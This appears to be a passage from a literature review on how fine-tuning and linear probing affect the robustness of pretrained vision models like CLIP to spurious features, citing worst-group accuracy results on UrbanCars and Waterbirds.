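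Later training can also reduce a pretrained model's robustness. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) found that zero-shot CLIP models did unusually well on ImageNet photographs without the usual spurious cues, given their accuracy on photographs with them. Training a linear classifier on ImageNet removed much of this advantage, even though the image encoder stayed the same. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) found that networks pretrained on ImageNet-21k were less vulnerable to spurious features than networks trained only on ImageNet-1k, but that fine-tuning on ImageNet-1k removed part of this benefit.

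Two shortcuts in the same dataset remain a serious problem for a linear classifier trained on CLIP features. *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (2026) reports that such a classifier had a worst-group accuracy of 38.7% on UrbanCars, about 45 points below its overall accuracy. The paper's correction method raised worst-group accuracy to 81.2%, which suggests that the features contained much more information about the car than the original classifier used.

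Fine-tuning the encoder as well can help, but apparently only if the data include minority examples. In *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, training a linear classifier on CLIP and then fine-tuning the whole model raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 61.6% to 72.6% at a 95% correlation. At a 100% correlation, which leaves no minority examples, it stayed at about 24%. The experiment used only one model size, so it doesn't show whether fine-tuning a larger CLIP model would help more or lead to more harmful memorization.
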